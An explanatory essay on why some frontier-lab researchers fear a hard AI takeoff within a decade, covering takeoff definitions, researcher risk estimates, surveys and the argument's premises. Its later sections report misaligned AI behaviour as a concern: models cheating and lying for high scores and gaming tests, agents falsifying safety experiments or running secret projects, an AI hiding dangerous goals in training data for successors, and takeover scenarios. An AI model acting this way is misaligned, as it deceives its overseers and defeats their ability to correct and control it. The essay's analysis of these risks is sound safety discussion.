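# Why some researchers at frontier AI labs fear a hard takeoff within ten years

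## What a hard takeoff is

A "takeoff" is the transition from AI at roughly human level to AI far above it. A hard (or fast) takeoff would take months or less, too little time for institutions to respond. A soft (or slow) takeoff would take years or decades, so people could learn from weaker systems along the way. Neither has happened yet. Some researchers at the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, fear that a hard takeoff could come within about ten years and could end in human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI.

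Their main reason is that AI may soon do the work of improving AI. The idea is about sixty years old.

### Good's argument

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), such a machine could design better machines than people can. There would "then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes the passage, including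 this condition, in *Superintelligence* (2014).

Good was in favour of building the machine. His summary of the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. He also guessed that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is a fair description of the neural networks behind today's AI. In a line quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. That didn't happen, but his argument doesn't depend on the date, because it only concerns what would follow if such a machine existed.

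But Good's argument doesn't justify "unquestionably". It shows that a machine could design a better one, but not how much better, or how long the design work would take. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good silently assumes the step repeats, so that the first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and so on. If each successor brought only half the gain of the one before, progress would level off rather than explode. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, presents his view as a fraction, in which the rate of improvement equals the effort going into the system divided by how hard the system is to improve. Smarter machines add to the effort, but the difficulty also rises if the easy improvements come first, and Good gives no reason to think that effort must grow faster than difficulty.

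Good's explosion also starts very late, with a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything. Current versions of the argument require much less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems add to the research workforce of the company that makes them, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems, which expand it further. To take part in that loop, an AI would only have to be good at AI research, even if it were bad at poetry or plumbing.

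### The terms in use today

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Ord uses the term broadly, applying it whether people still do nearly all the work or AI does all of it, and even if the gains soon fizzle out. "Self" is also used loosely, since a system that builds an entirely new successor counts as much as one that edits its own files.

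The loop might lead to an intelligence explosion, which Chan and colleagues define as an AI-driven acceleration that squeezes years of AI progress into months or less. They focus on explosions driven by software alone, meaning better algorithms, data and code, with little new compute (the computing hardware and running time that developers use to train and run AI systems and test ideas). A company can put an improved AI system to work on its successor almost at once, but better chips require new factories and data centres that take years to build. A software-driven intelligence explosion is therefore the most likely route to a takeoff that takes only months.

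Three more terms concern the AI that a hard takeoff would produce. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and a misaligned system pursues something else. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems. Good's word "docile" covered roughly what researchers now divide into alignment and control. The loop makes both harder to secure, because a misaligned system that helps build its successor could tamper with it.

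Lab researchers today mostly speak of "recursive self-improvement" or an "intelligence explosion". Chan's paper, whose co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, uses "intelligence explosion" in its title. "Hard takeoff" is the older name for the fast version. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, was defending a "hard takeoff" model in 2013. The reference entry *AI Takeoff* lists "soft" and "hard" as alternatives to "slow" and "fast", and adds the slang term "FOOM".

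In this literature, an explosion can be enormous and still eventually stop. Ord reserves the word "singularity" for its mathematical sense, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date, and he doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI system to follow such a curve all the way. Bostrom avoids the word because writers have used it in too many senses.

"Intelligence explosion" describes the pace of progress, while "hard takeoff" describes how quickly AI gets from human level to far above it. If AI research went through four years of progress in six months and then stalled, with the best systems still about as capable as a good human expert, that would be an intelligence explosion without a hard takeoff. There could also be a hard takeoff without an intelligence explosion, if the distance from human level to far above it turned out to be short enough for AI to cover in months at an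 ordinary pace. Bostrom takes this possibility seriously, and pictures AI as a train that may well run through "Humanville Station" without slowing down. But people who fear a hard takeoff mostly do so because they expect an intelligence explosion.

### Where the line falls between hard and soft

The obvious way to classify takeoffs is by how long they last, as Bostrom does in *Superintelligence*. Daniel Kokotajlo summarises Bostrom's three categories in an article for the research group AI Impacts: a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one takes months or years, and a fast one takes minutes to days. Bostrom was interested in speed because it determines which responses are feasible. For example, governments could conceivably agree on a treaty during a takeoff of thirty years, but not during one of thirty hours.

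Cotton-Barratt and Ord draw the boundaries differently, calling a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades. A six-month takeoff is therefore "moderate" on Bostrom's scale and "fast" on theirs. This causes confusion, because an objection to Bostrom's fast takeoff may not apply to theirs. For example, Chan and colleagues note that a single training run, the long computation that produces a new model, can currently take three months or more. That is a good reason to doubt that AI will go from human level to superintelligence over a weekend, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could do so within a year. The lab researchers mostly fear a takeoff that takes months, so "hard takeoff" here means one that takes months or less.

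Another weakness of clock definitions is that nobody knows exactly when to start or stop the clock. AI systems are already far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so "roughly human level" could cover a period of years. Cotton-Barratt and Ord offer two different end points, AI that far exceeds us in almost all areas or a world in which AI does almost all the economically productive work. These could be far apart, since a superintelligent system might exist for years before it took over the work of farms, hospitals and building sites.

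Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tried to avoid the problem by defining takeoff speed in terms of world output, which statisticians already measure. In his 2018 post "Takeoff Speeds", which Kokotajlo quotes, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a one-year interval. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. A takeoff is fast if output doubles within a single year without a four-year doubling first.

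Even a "slow takeoff" in Christiano's sense would be the fastest global boom on record, with AI transforming the economy while still fairly limited. Bostrom calculated that if the world economy kept growing at the pace of the previous fifty years, it would be 4.8 times richer by 2050 and about 34 times richer by 2100, doubling about every eighteen years. A doubling in four years needs growth of about 19 percent a year, and a doubling in one year needs 100 percent. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, but according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of his debate with Yudkowsky, he still gave a fast one about one chance in three.

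Kokotajlo applied the same test to history. Using estimates of gross world product, he looked for times when the world economy doubled in some number of years without first having doubled within four times that number. He found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years, and it probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. By this measure the Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff, and a fast one now would be the first in about five thousand years. The early cases are weak evidence because the records are sparse, and because a takeoff that lasted a thousand years may have little in common with one that lasts a year.

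A more basic problem with Christiano's test is that it measures economic output, while the fear is about capability. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves steadily for years but makes up such a small part of the economy that total output barely moves until the very end. If AI accounts for a thousandth of world output, it can grow tenfold and add less than one percent to the total. That takeoff might count as fast under Christiano's test, although engineers would have seen it coming for years. In the reverse case, limited AI systems double world output over four years, and then the best of them go from human level to superintelligence in three months. This counts as slow under Christiano's test because the four-year doubling came first. Judged by the time from human level to superintelligence, it is a hard takeoff, and people would still have only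 those three months to respond to the final jump. They would, however, have had four years of obvious warning, and Christiano's definition is useful mainly for drawing attention to that. It concerns the state of the world just before superintelligence, whereas Bostrom's speeds concern how long the last stretch takes.

### How soon, how long and how smooth

People who argue about takeoff often run together its starting date, its length and the shape of the curve.

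When a takeoff starts and how long it lasts are separate questions. Someone could expect human-level AI in fifty years and superintelligence within a week after that, or human-level AI next year followed by three decades of slow improvement. In "a hard takeoff within ten years", "within ten years" refers to the start and "hard" to the length, and each claim needs its own evidence. Some evidence bears on both, since AI that could do AI research would probably make the takeoff start sooner and take less time.

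The shape of the curve depends on whether capability jumps above its earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives the usual definition of such a jump, called a discontinuity (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks). A discontinuity occurs when an advance pushes some measure of progress well above the level the past trend predicts. Its size is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate. If AI systems had been gaining ten points a year on some test and a new one gained sixty overnight, that would be a discontinuity of about six years. A discontinuity doesn't have to start a takeoff, because the next system might gain nothing.

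A hard takeoff does not need a discontinuity either. In a hypothetical case, the longest task AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need for it, has doubled in length every two months since records began. When a member of parliament introduces a bill to regulate AI, the best system can do one working day's worth of work. The bill becomes law eighteen months later, which is quick for a complicated statute. By then the length has doubled nine times, so a law written for systems that could do a day's work applies to systems that can complete a task of 512 working days, about two years of a skilled person's labour. Yet on a graph where each step up the vertical axis is a doubling, the whole history is a straight line, and no month looks different from the one before.

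The hypothetical two-month doubling illustrates the problem that worries Chan and colleagues. They expect progress during an intelligence explosion to outrun normal policymaking, and they conclude that governments would have to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence came in. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that improving institutions that now move slowly is feasible only if the work is done before the explosion begins.

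## What researchers at the labs have said, and how far to trust it

Within about a week in September 2026, four current or recently departed researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about where AI development is heading, and so did a new member of OpenAI's board. The five were talking about different outcomes over different periods, and only two of them gave a number.

### The statements of September 2026

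Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of Chan's paper, spoke first. On 6 September, he wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that OpenAI's internal results had given him "a strong expectation" that AI could keep improving at its present speed until it reached recursive self-improvement. He called for "extreme caution". He believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up its models at maximum speed for much longer. His concern is that people will drop out of the process that improves AI and lose control of the future as a result. The essay isn't about extinction and gives no probability of it. He also says that OpenAI steers its own research towards recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier.

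Two days later Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Outlook India reports that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In his most widely shared line, he wrote that AI's own builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". He was describing what his colleagues believe, and the claim includes no probability, so "could" might mean anything from a remote chance to a likely one.

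Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied within hours that Coxon was right. He wrote of the chance that AI kills all humans, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." According to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*, he called the risk from existing models "low" and said he was worried about rapid advances and self-improvement. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one.

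Hubinger's figure is a minimum, so his actual estimate could be 11 percent or 50 percent. It also counts only disasters that kill everyone. His decade runs to 2036, several years past Coxon's deadline. He backed Coxon's claim about what researchers believe, but he gave no estimate for the period to 2030.

Samuel Marks, another senior Anthropic researcher, also described what AI developers believe. In the post that The Peak quotes, he included "similarly bad outcomes" alongside extinction and said this could happen "in the next few years", but he gave no probability.

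The fullest statement came on 9 September from Paul Christiano, whose definition of a slow takeoff appeared above. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), and later worked on AI standards for the US government. He now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, and is a non-voting observer on the company's board. So he helps oversee OpenAI but isn't one of its researchers.

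In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three in a footnote. Loss of control is a broader outcome than extinction, but he wrote that "most people could die" if people permanently lose control of a superintelligence.

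He also came closest to describing a hard takeoff. He thinks the six months after AI research is fully automated could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believes the result would be superintelligence. That would be a takeoff of months, though he calls it a "rapid intelligence explosion". Pachocki wrote of "recursive self-improvement" and Coxon of "self-improving superintelligence".

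### Christiano's figures in November

Christiano returned to the subject on 10 November, when he opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes him telling the audience that for most of them "the most likely reason they will die is because of an AI accident". For that to be true, an AI accident must be more likely to kill them than cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, which accounts for roughly a quarter of deaths. The remark therefore implies a lifetime risk of at least about a quarter, but not necessarily one above half.

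In the same lecture, Christiano gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year misaligned AI would stop people from going about their lives normally. This is the broadest outcome in any of the statements, since it includes collateral damage as well as death and enslavement. He also put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip", but he was describing what would happen if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, and he gave no one-year limit in that sentence. Wilkins (2026) quotes the sentence in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, but opens the article by suggesting that a coin toss may be humanity's best odds over the next year or so.

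In a podcast released six days later, he said the risk of an AI takeover was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He said it would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that the board member was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board.

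Constantin's one-year estimate may have risen from 4 percent to 10 percent in ten weeks. He lists what changed his view, including hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems produced in about a month. But he gave the 10 percent as an order of magnitude, and 4 percent would also round to 10 percent that way, because 4 is closer to 10 than to 1 by ratio. We therefore can't tell from these figures how much his estimate changed.

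### What the companies say

These probabilities are individual researchers' estimates, not their companies'. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* points out that Hubinger gave a personal view and that Anthropic has not assigned a 10 percent probability to extinction. Anthropic had not commented on its employees' posts when The AZB published *Anthropic Safety Researcher Warns AI Could Pose Existential Risk*.

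Anthropic's language is more guarded. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* quotes the company as saying in June that full recursive self-improvement "might increase the risks of humans losing control over AI systems". In its August safety report, Anthropic rated the present risk from certain forms of misalignment as low. It also rated the risk of catastrophe from automated research as low, though The AZB notes that it was less confident of this than before. Hubinger agrees that today's models pose little risk, and goes further than his employer only by putting a number on future risk.

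Pachocki's essay falls between a personal view and a company position. He writes as "I", but OpenAI published the essay on its website, and in it he says the company will hold back further scaling on its own if it needs to.

There is also some evidence that concern extends well beyond these five people. In July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace frontier AI development. But someone could sign it because they see a 1 percent chance of extinction, or because they worry about something else.

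### Twenty-five interviews

People who post warnings on X are not a random sample of lab researchers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives a better picture of ordinary opinion. It reports interviews with 25 researchers about AI systems that can do AI research, held in August and September 2025, a year before the public statements. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and the participants were anonymous.

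Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 transcripts, was that it would amplify all the other risks. If AI could help someone design a biological weapon, for example, faster AI progress would bring that danger sooner. In 17 transcripts, the fear was that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. In six, the concern was that power would become concentrated, because the first company or country to automate its research might pull permanently ahead.

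However, 16 transcripts contained technical doubts about explosive growth. A shortage of compute came up in 11 interviews, although some participants thought engineers could get around it. Only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement at all.

If 20 of the 25 participants ranked automated research among the most serious risks and 16 doubted explosive growth, at least 11 did both. So many of them took an intelligence explosion seriously as a danger without being sure that it would happen.

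Field and colleagues found that lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through incremental improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and one lab researcher rejected an "all or nothing view" and expected the change to be gradual.

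The participants also said that people at the labs discussed recursive self-improvement regularly, and that their leaders encouraged them to. But one PhD student said that anyone who raised the subject in academia risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor from China said that people there mostly thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies cared more about applications and making money.

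The study has several weaknesses, some of which it acknowledges. It invited 182 people, but about six in seven did not take part, and those who cared about the subject were probably more likely to agree. Ten participants came through recommendations or through contacts from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers that also funded the study. Another seven had published on relevant topics, as advocates or critics. The study sought out contrarians, which broadens the range of opinion but doesn't make the proportions representative. The "leading researchers" mentioned in the abstract include five PhD students.

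Turning conversations into counts also creates problems. One author sorted the transcripts into themes, and no second reader checked the results. If 17 people brought up the fear that society would adapt too slowly, that doesn't mean the other eight would have disagreed if asked directly.

Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified each participant's position for the charts that compare labs with academia. The example prompt gives the type of organisation the participant works for. Including this is questionable, because Claude may be more likely to classify an ambiguous remark as sceptical when the prompt identifies the speaker as an academic, which would exaggerate the split.

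The results also contain an unexplained mismatch. In the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected labs or governments to reserve the most capable research systems for internal use. In the body, half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question expected labs to keep such systems internal. The two figures may refer to slightly different questions, but the mismatch is a reason to treat the counts as approximate.

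### Are the warnings marketing?

Hubinger posted his estimate weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that the posts had shocked her and that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing". Her suspicion has some logic, because a product that might end the world would have to be very powerful, and investors value powerful products.

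But it would be a strange advertisement. Hubinger told potential investors that his employer has no plan for controlling what it is trying to build. Hall herself said she would plead with investors not to put money into such a company. Coxon had already resigned when he wrote that the warning was "not a marketing stunt", and he was accusing Anthropic of irresponsibility, an accusation companies don't usually want in the news before they sell shares.

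The warnings also predate the listing. According to Axios, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped found modern AI, has put the chance of extinction from AI at 10 to 20 percent, and Elon Musk has put it as high as 20 percent. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly", which could include much besides extinction. The underlying argument is older than the companies. Good made it in 1965, and Bostrom published his book the year before OpenAI was founded.

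This reply is only partly convincing. Musk and Amodei run companies that need investors whether or not a listing is coming. A startup founder in the Field interviews said that labs have to raise another $20 billion every year. Hinton is a better source here because he has no AI company to finance.

The 2025 interviews are better evidence still, because lab researchers expressed much the same fears under a promise of anonymity, when they had no publicity to gain. They could be deceiving themselves, since people tend to believe things that make their work seem important. But deliberate marketing is unlikely to explain fears they shared anonymously.

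The charge of exaggeration has more force against claims about capability than against warnings of danger. Some of the more sceptical participants told Field and colleagues that labs have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do, because they answer to investors and not to peer reviewers. Pachocki's "strong expectation" rests on internal results that outsiders can't examine. A lab that wanted to mislead investors would choose this kind of claim, because saying that its models will soon improve themselves sells shares much better than saying that they may kill people.

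Wilkins makes a different complaint about sincerity, asking why Christiano sits on OpenAI's board if he believes what he says. Wilkins compares this to Miles Dyson, the engineer in *Terminator 2*, going on with his job after learning what his invention will do.

Coxon says that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe no one else will act responsibly, so they feel they have to get there first. Someone who believes this has a reason to stay however frightened they are. Christiano has a similar reason, since he thinks OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". These beliefs are also convenient for anyone who enjoys working at a lab, so staying is weak evidence either way about whether someone's fear is real. Resigning is better evidence because it requires a sacrifice.

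### Who goes to work at a lab

Lab researchers who sincerely fear a hard takeoff could all be wrong in the same direction if the same belief drew them to the labs. Those in the Field interviews raised this possibility themselves, saying that "deep believers" often leave academia for the frontier labs.

People who expect an intelligence explosion may be more likely to join a lab. That alone could produce a large difference between the views of lab researchers and outsiders in a survey, even if nobody had learned anything or changed their mind. For example, a field might have 1,000 researchers, 200 of whom expect an intelligence explosion. If half of those 200 join a lab because they want to be where it happens, and 100 of the other 800 also join, then half of the researchers at labs will expect an explosion, compared with one in eight elsewhere.

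Self-selection is probably strongest among people who work on alignment, like Hubinger and Christiano, because few people choose that career unless they already think AI could be catastrophic. It's less of a problem for Coxon and Pachocki, who worked on making models more capable.

Academic opinion isn't an unbiased guide to the field either. One professor told Field and colleagues that scepticism is part of academic culture and that anyone who doesn't criticise seems not to know enough. A lab researcher said that academics avoid the topic for fear of losing funding. Academic opinion may be too calm because believers keep quiet, just as lab opinion may be too alarmed because believers move to the labs.

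The main reply to the selection objection is that lab researchers know things that other people don't. A former lab researcher in the interviews recalled what the systems could do two years ago and two years before that, and all the arguments at the time that progress would stall, which "just turned out to be false". Pachocki dates his alarm to a night in mid-2023, when he and a colleague stayed at the office after seeing early results from their work on reasoning models and wondered how to alert people. He told this story three years later, so it isn't independent evidence, but it is at least an example of someone reacting to a result.

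Selection can't easily explain why Christiano has become more worried about the near term. He has worried about AI for a long time, but he defended a slower takeoff in his debate with Yudkowsky. He left OpenAI in 2021, and in September 2026 he attributed his present view to the recent trajectory of capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment.

Insiders can see how fast models are improving, how much of the research the models already do, and how often they misbehave, so they should be better than outsiders at judging whether AI research will soon be automated. They have much less of an advantage in judging whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, because nobody at any lab has seen one. Hubinger's estimate depends on both questions, and his job helps him mainly with the first.

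### What surveys find

Surveys cover more people than a handful of posts, but the questions they ask are often vaguer.

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine people agreed to make their answers public. The median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 percent.

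The sample was clearly self-selected, as the organisers themselves cautioned. Someone who put the risk at one in a thousand would have little reason to lead an organisation devoted to it or travel to the summit, and nobody in the published sample answered below 5 percent.

Respondents also interpreted the question differently. One put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought that might not even be bad. On average, the attendees leaned slightly towards devoting fewer resources to the danger of misaligned AI taking over, while 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. So the median of 25 percent doesn't mean that this group worries mostly about AI killing everyone.

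In autumn 2023, AI Impacts surveyed a much less selected group of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. It asked them how likely AI was to lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5 percent on two versions of the question and 10 percent on one that specified human inability to control advanced AI as the cause. Depending on the version, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance.

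The typical published researcher was therefore far less worried than the typical summit attendee, but a probability of 10 percent was not a fringe opinion in the field. This doesn't mean that half the field agrees with Hubinger, because he was speaking of ten years, whereas one version of the survey question allowed a hundred and the others had no time limit. A researcher who put the risk at 10 percent over a century might put it at 1 percent over the next decade. Hubinger also counted only extinction. But the survey is three years old, and many of those researchers may have changed their minds since.

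Some people with no stake in the labs are also concerned. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, over half of the respondents said that the risk of a potentially catastrophic loss of human control over AI was at or above the level they considered acceptable. This doesn't show how likely they thought such a loss was, since one person might find a 1 percent risk unacceptable while another would tolerate 10 percent. The Institute's summary is also hard to interpret. It describes a "sizable minority" who fear losing control of AI, then says that respondents are "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. Perhaps some of them took "outside human control" to mean only working without supervision.

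Even the estimates of the two people who gave numbers in September are hard to compare. Christiano's 15 percent over three years is a little over 5 percent a year, which would add up to about 42 percent over Hubinger's ten years if the yearly risk stayed constant. That could still be consistent with Hubinger's "above 10 percent", because Hubinger gave only a lower bound and Christiano was estimating loss of control, which some or all of humanity might survive. The yearly risk also may not stay constant, if most of the danger falls in the few months when AI first overtakes people.

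### Ten percent of what?

Nobody has ever built a superintelligence, so there is no record of how often it goes wrong, whereas insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from records of millions of houses. Forecasters also can't practise this kind of prediction. A meteorologist who gives a 10 percent chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred forecasts knows whether those probabilities were accurate. Someone forecasting human extinction gets no such feedback, and nobody would be alive to check the forecast if it came true.

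People can estimate the probability of the event by breaking it into steps and multiplying the probabilities. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance of superintelligence within ten years, a 50 percent chance that it is misaligned if it arrives, and a 50 percent chance that it kills everyone if it is misaligned. The result is 12.5 percent, which is consistent with Hubinger's floor. If each step is 25 percent instead, the result is 1.6 percent, and if each is 80 percent, it is 51 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how people who differ moderately at every step can reach final estimates that differ by a factor of more than thirty.

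Christiano says his figures express his subjective beliefs and "roughly how big I think the problem is", and that he has no model that produces precise or stable estimates. Similarly, Axios explains that inside a lab, a 10 percent "p(doom)", slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

Without a base rate, the difference between an estimate of 10 percent and one of 12 percent can be ignored. But someone who says 0.1 percent has no records to work from either, so the lack of a base rate doesn't justify replacing 10 percent with zero. The exact figure may not matter much for deciding what to do. Axios imagines Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. No regulator would let that aircraft fly even if the chance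 were one in a hundred.

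## How a hard takeoff would make the next ten years dangerous

The argument behind these warnings has four premises:

1. Within ten years, AI systems will do most or all of the research that produces new AI systems.
2. The loop will then compress years of progress into months and take AI from roughly human level to superintelligence.
3. Developers won't yet have a reliable way to align or control a superintelligence.
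4. Companies and governments will react more slowly than the loop runs, so nobody will stop or correct it in time.

If all four premises are true, people will probably lose control of AI within the decade, and humanity could die out as a result. This is alarming even if the premises are uncertain, because a modest chance of extinction is still a serious risk.

### What each premise adds

The ten-year timeline depends on how soon AI can do AI research. If that took another forty years, the same danger might still come, but people would have that time to prepare. A hard takeoff could happen sooner by Bostrom's other route, in which AI improving at an ordinary pace passes through human level quickly. But most lab researchers who expect a hard takeoff soon would lose their main reason for expecting it.

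The speed of a hard takeoff comes from the premise about compression. If that premise is false, AI systems could do all the research while progress continues at about its present rate, perhaps because experiments use up scarce compute. Automating research would still carry risks, and in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) separate these from the risks of rapid improvement. They count a lab's research as mostly automated once giving up its AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. By then, an agent with goals of its own could falsify a safety experiment or run secret projects on the company's computers even if capabilities were rising slowly, though the staff would then have years to catch it.

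If the premise about alignment were false, fast progress could be wonderful. Chan and colleagues mention medical cures arriving years or decades early. Unfortunately, safety researchers dispute this premise less than any of the others. Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, thinks the companies' plans might work, but according to Reed's summary of a June 2026 interview, he sees no compelling evidence that they would keep working as AI goes from human-level to superhuman.

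Christiano thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, as Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano*. The odds that at least one approach works could still be better than even. For example, three independent approaches, each with a 40 percent chance of working, would give developers a 78 percent chance that at least one worked. But the approaches probably aren't independent, because most require someone to judge the work of a system smarter than the judge. Developers would also need to know which approach had worked.

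Christiano is pessimistic partly because of how current models behave. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) summarises his view that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

If companies and governments could react within days, they could stop a takeoff while alignment was still unsolved, but the argument assumes they react too slowly. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices take over two years to prepare, so a company that began on the first day of a six-month takeoff would still be preparing most of them eighteen months after it ended. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out that arms control regimes such as the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty took decades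 to build, and that more intelligence can't make elections happen sooner than a constitution dictates.

These four premises support only the conclusion that humans would lose control. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes Christiano's definition of an AI takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as someone trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the takeover, or soon afterwards if the planet became uninhabitable. This does not imply that everyone would die, or that many people certainly would. Extinction requires a further premise, that the systems in charge would kill everyone, either deliberately or as a side effect of something else.

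### Why speed leaves so little time

In a hard takeoff, events would speed up but human thinking would not, so people would have less time to make each decision. Forethought illustrates this with a thought experiment in which the technological and political developments of 1925 to 2025 all happen within ten years. About 200 days pass between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. He would be no worse off if he could also think ten times faster, but people can't. The mismatch would be the same if a century of technological change happened at its normal pace but everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

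Safety research has the same problem to the extent that people do it. Suppose a company spends 90 days reviewing each new model for dangerous behaviour. If AI were advancing at ten times today's pace, it would advance as much during the review as it now does in 900 days, or about two and a half years. In one of Chan and colleagues' calculations, AI progress reaches that pace about a year and a half after full automation.

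According to Anthropic, its Claude Opus 3 model could complete software tasks in March 2024 that take people about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could manage tasks that take them twelve hours. At ten times that pace, the same progress would take about ten weeks, and reviewers who started work on the first model would still be writing their report when the second one appeared.

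The company could cut its reviews to nine days to keep up with the models, but reviewers would then have nine days to understand something that used to take them 90. AI could do some of the checking, though someone would have to check its work. In BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano predicts that people will soon find large parts of AI development "extremely hard" to follow and will have to rely on AI to review other AI.

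Safety work already has trouble keeping up with AI development at today's pace. Anthropic creates simulated environments to train and test its models. It froze and overhauled part of that system after finding that its checks were struggling to keep up with the number of new environments, according to Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything*. Human code review has also become a bottleneck at Anthropic. A company racing its competitors will be tempted to clear that kind of bottleneck by reviewing less.

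#### Faults that pass from one system to the next

Developers would have less time to test each system before it starts building its successor, so they would be more likely to miss a fault, and the successor may inherit it. For example, a model that has learned to game its tests may accidentally reward the same habit in the next model if it grades that model's work. Anthropic warns that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound this way, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

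Ord notes that a single unaligned AI might also corrupt every later system on purpose. Clymer and colleagues describe how it could do this by hiding dangerous goals in the large volumes of training data that AI systems now write for one another.

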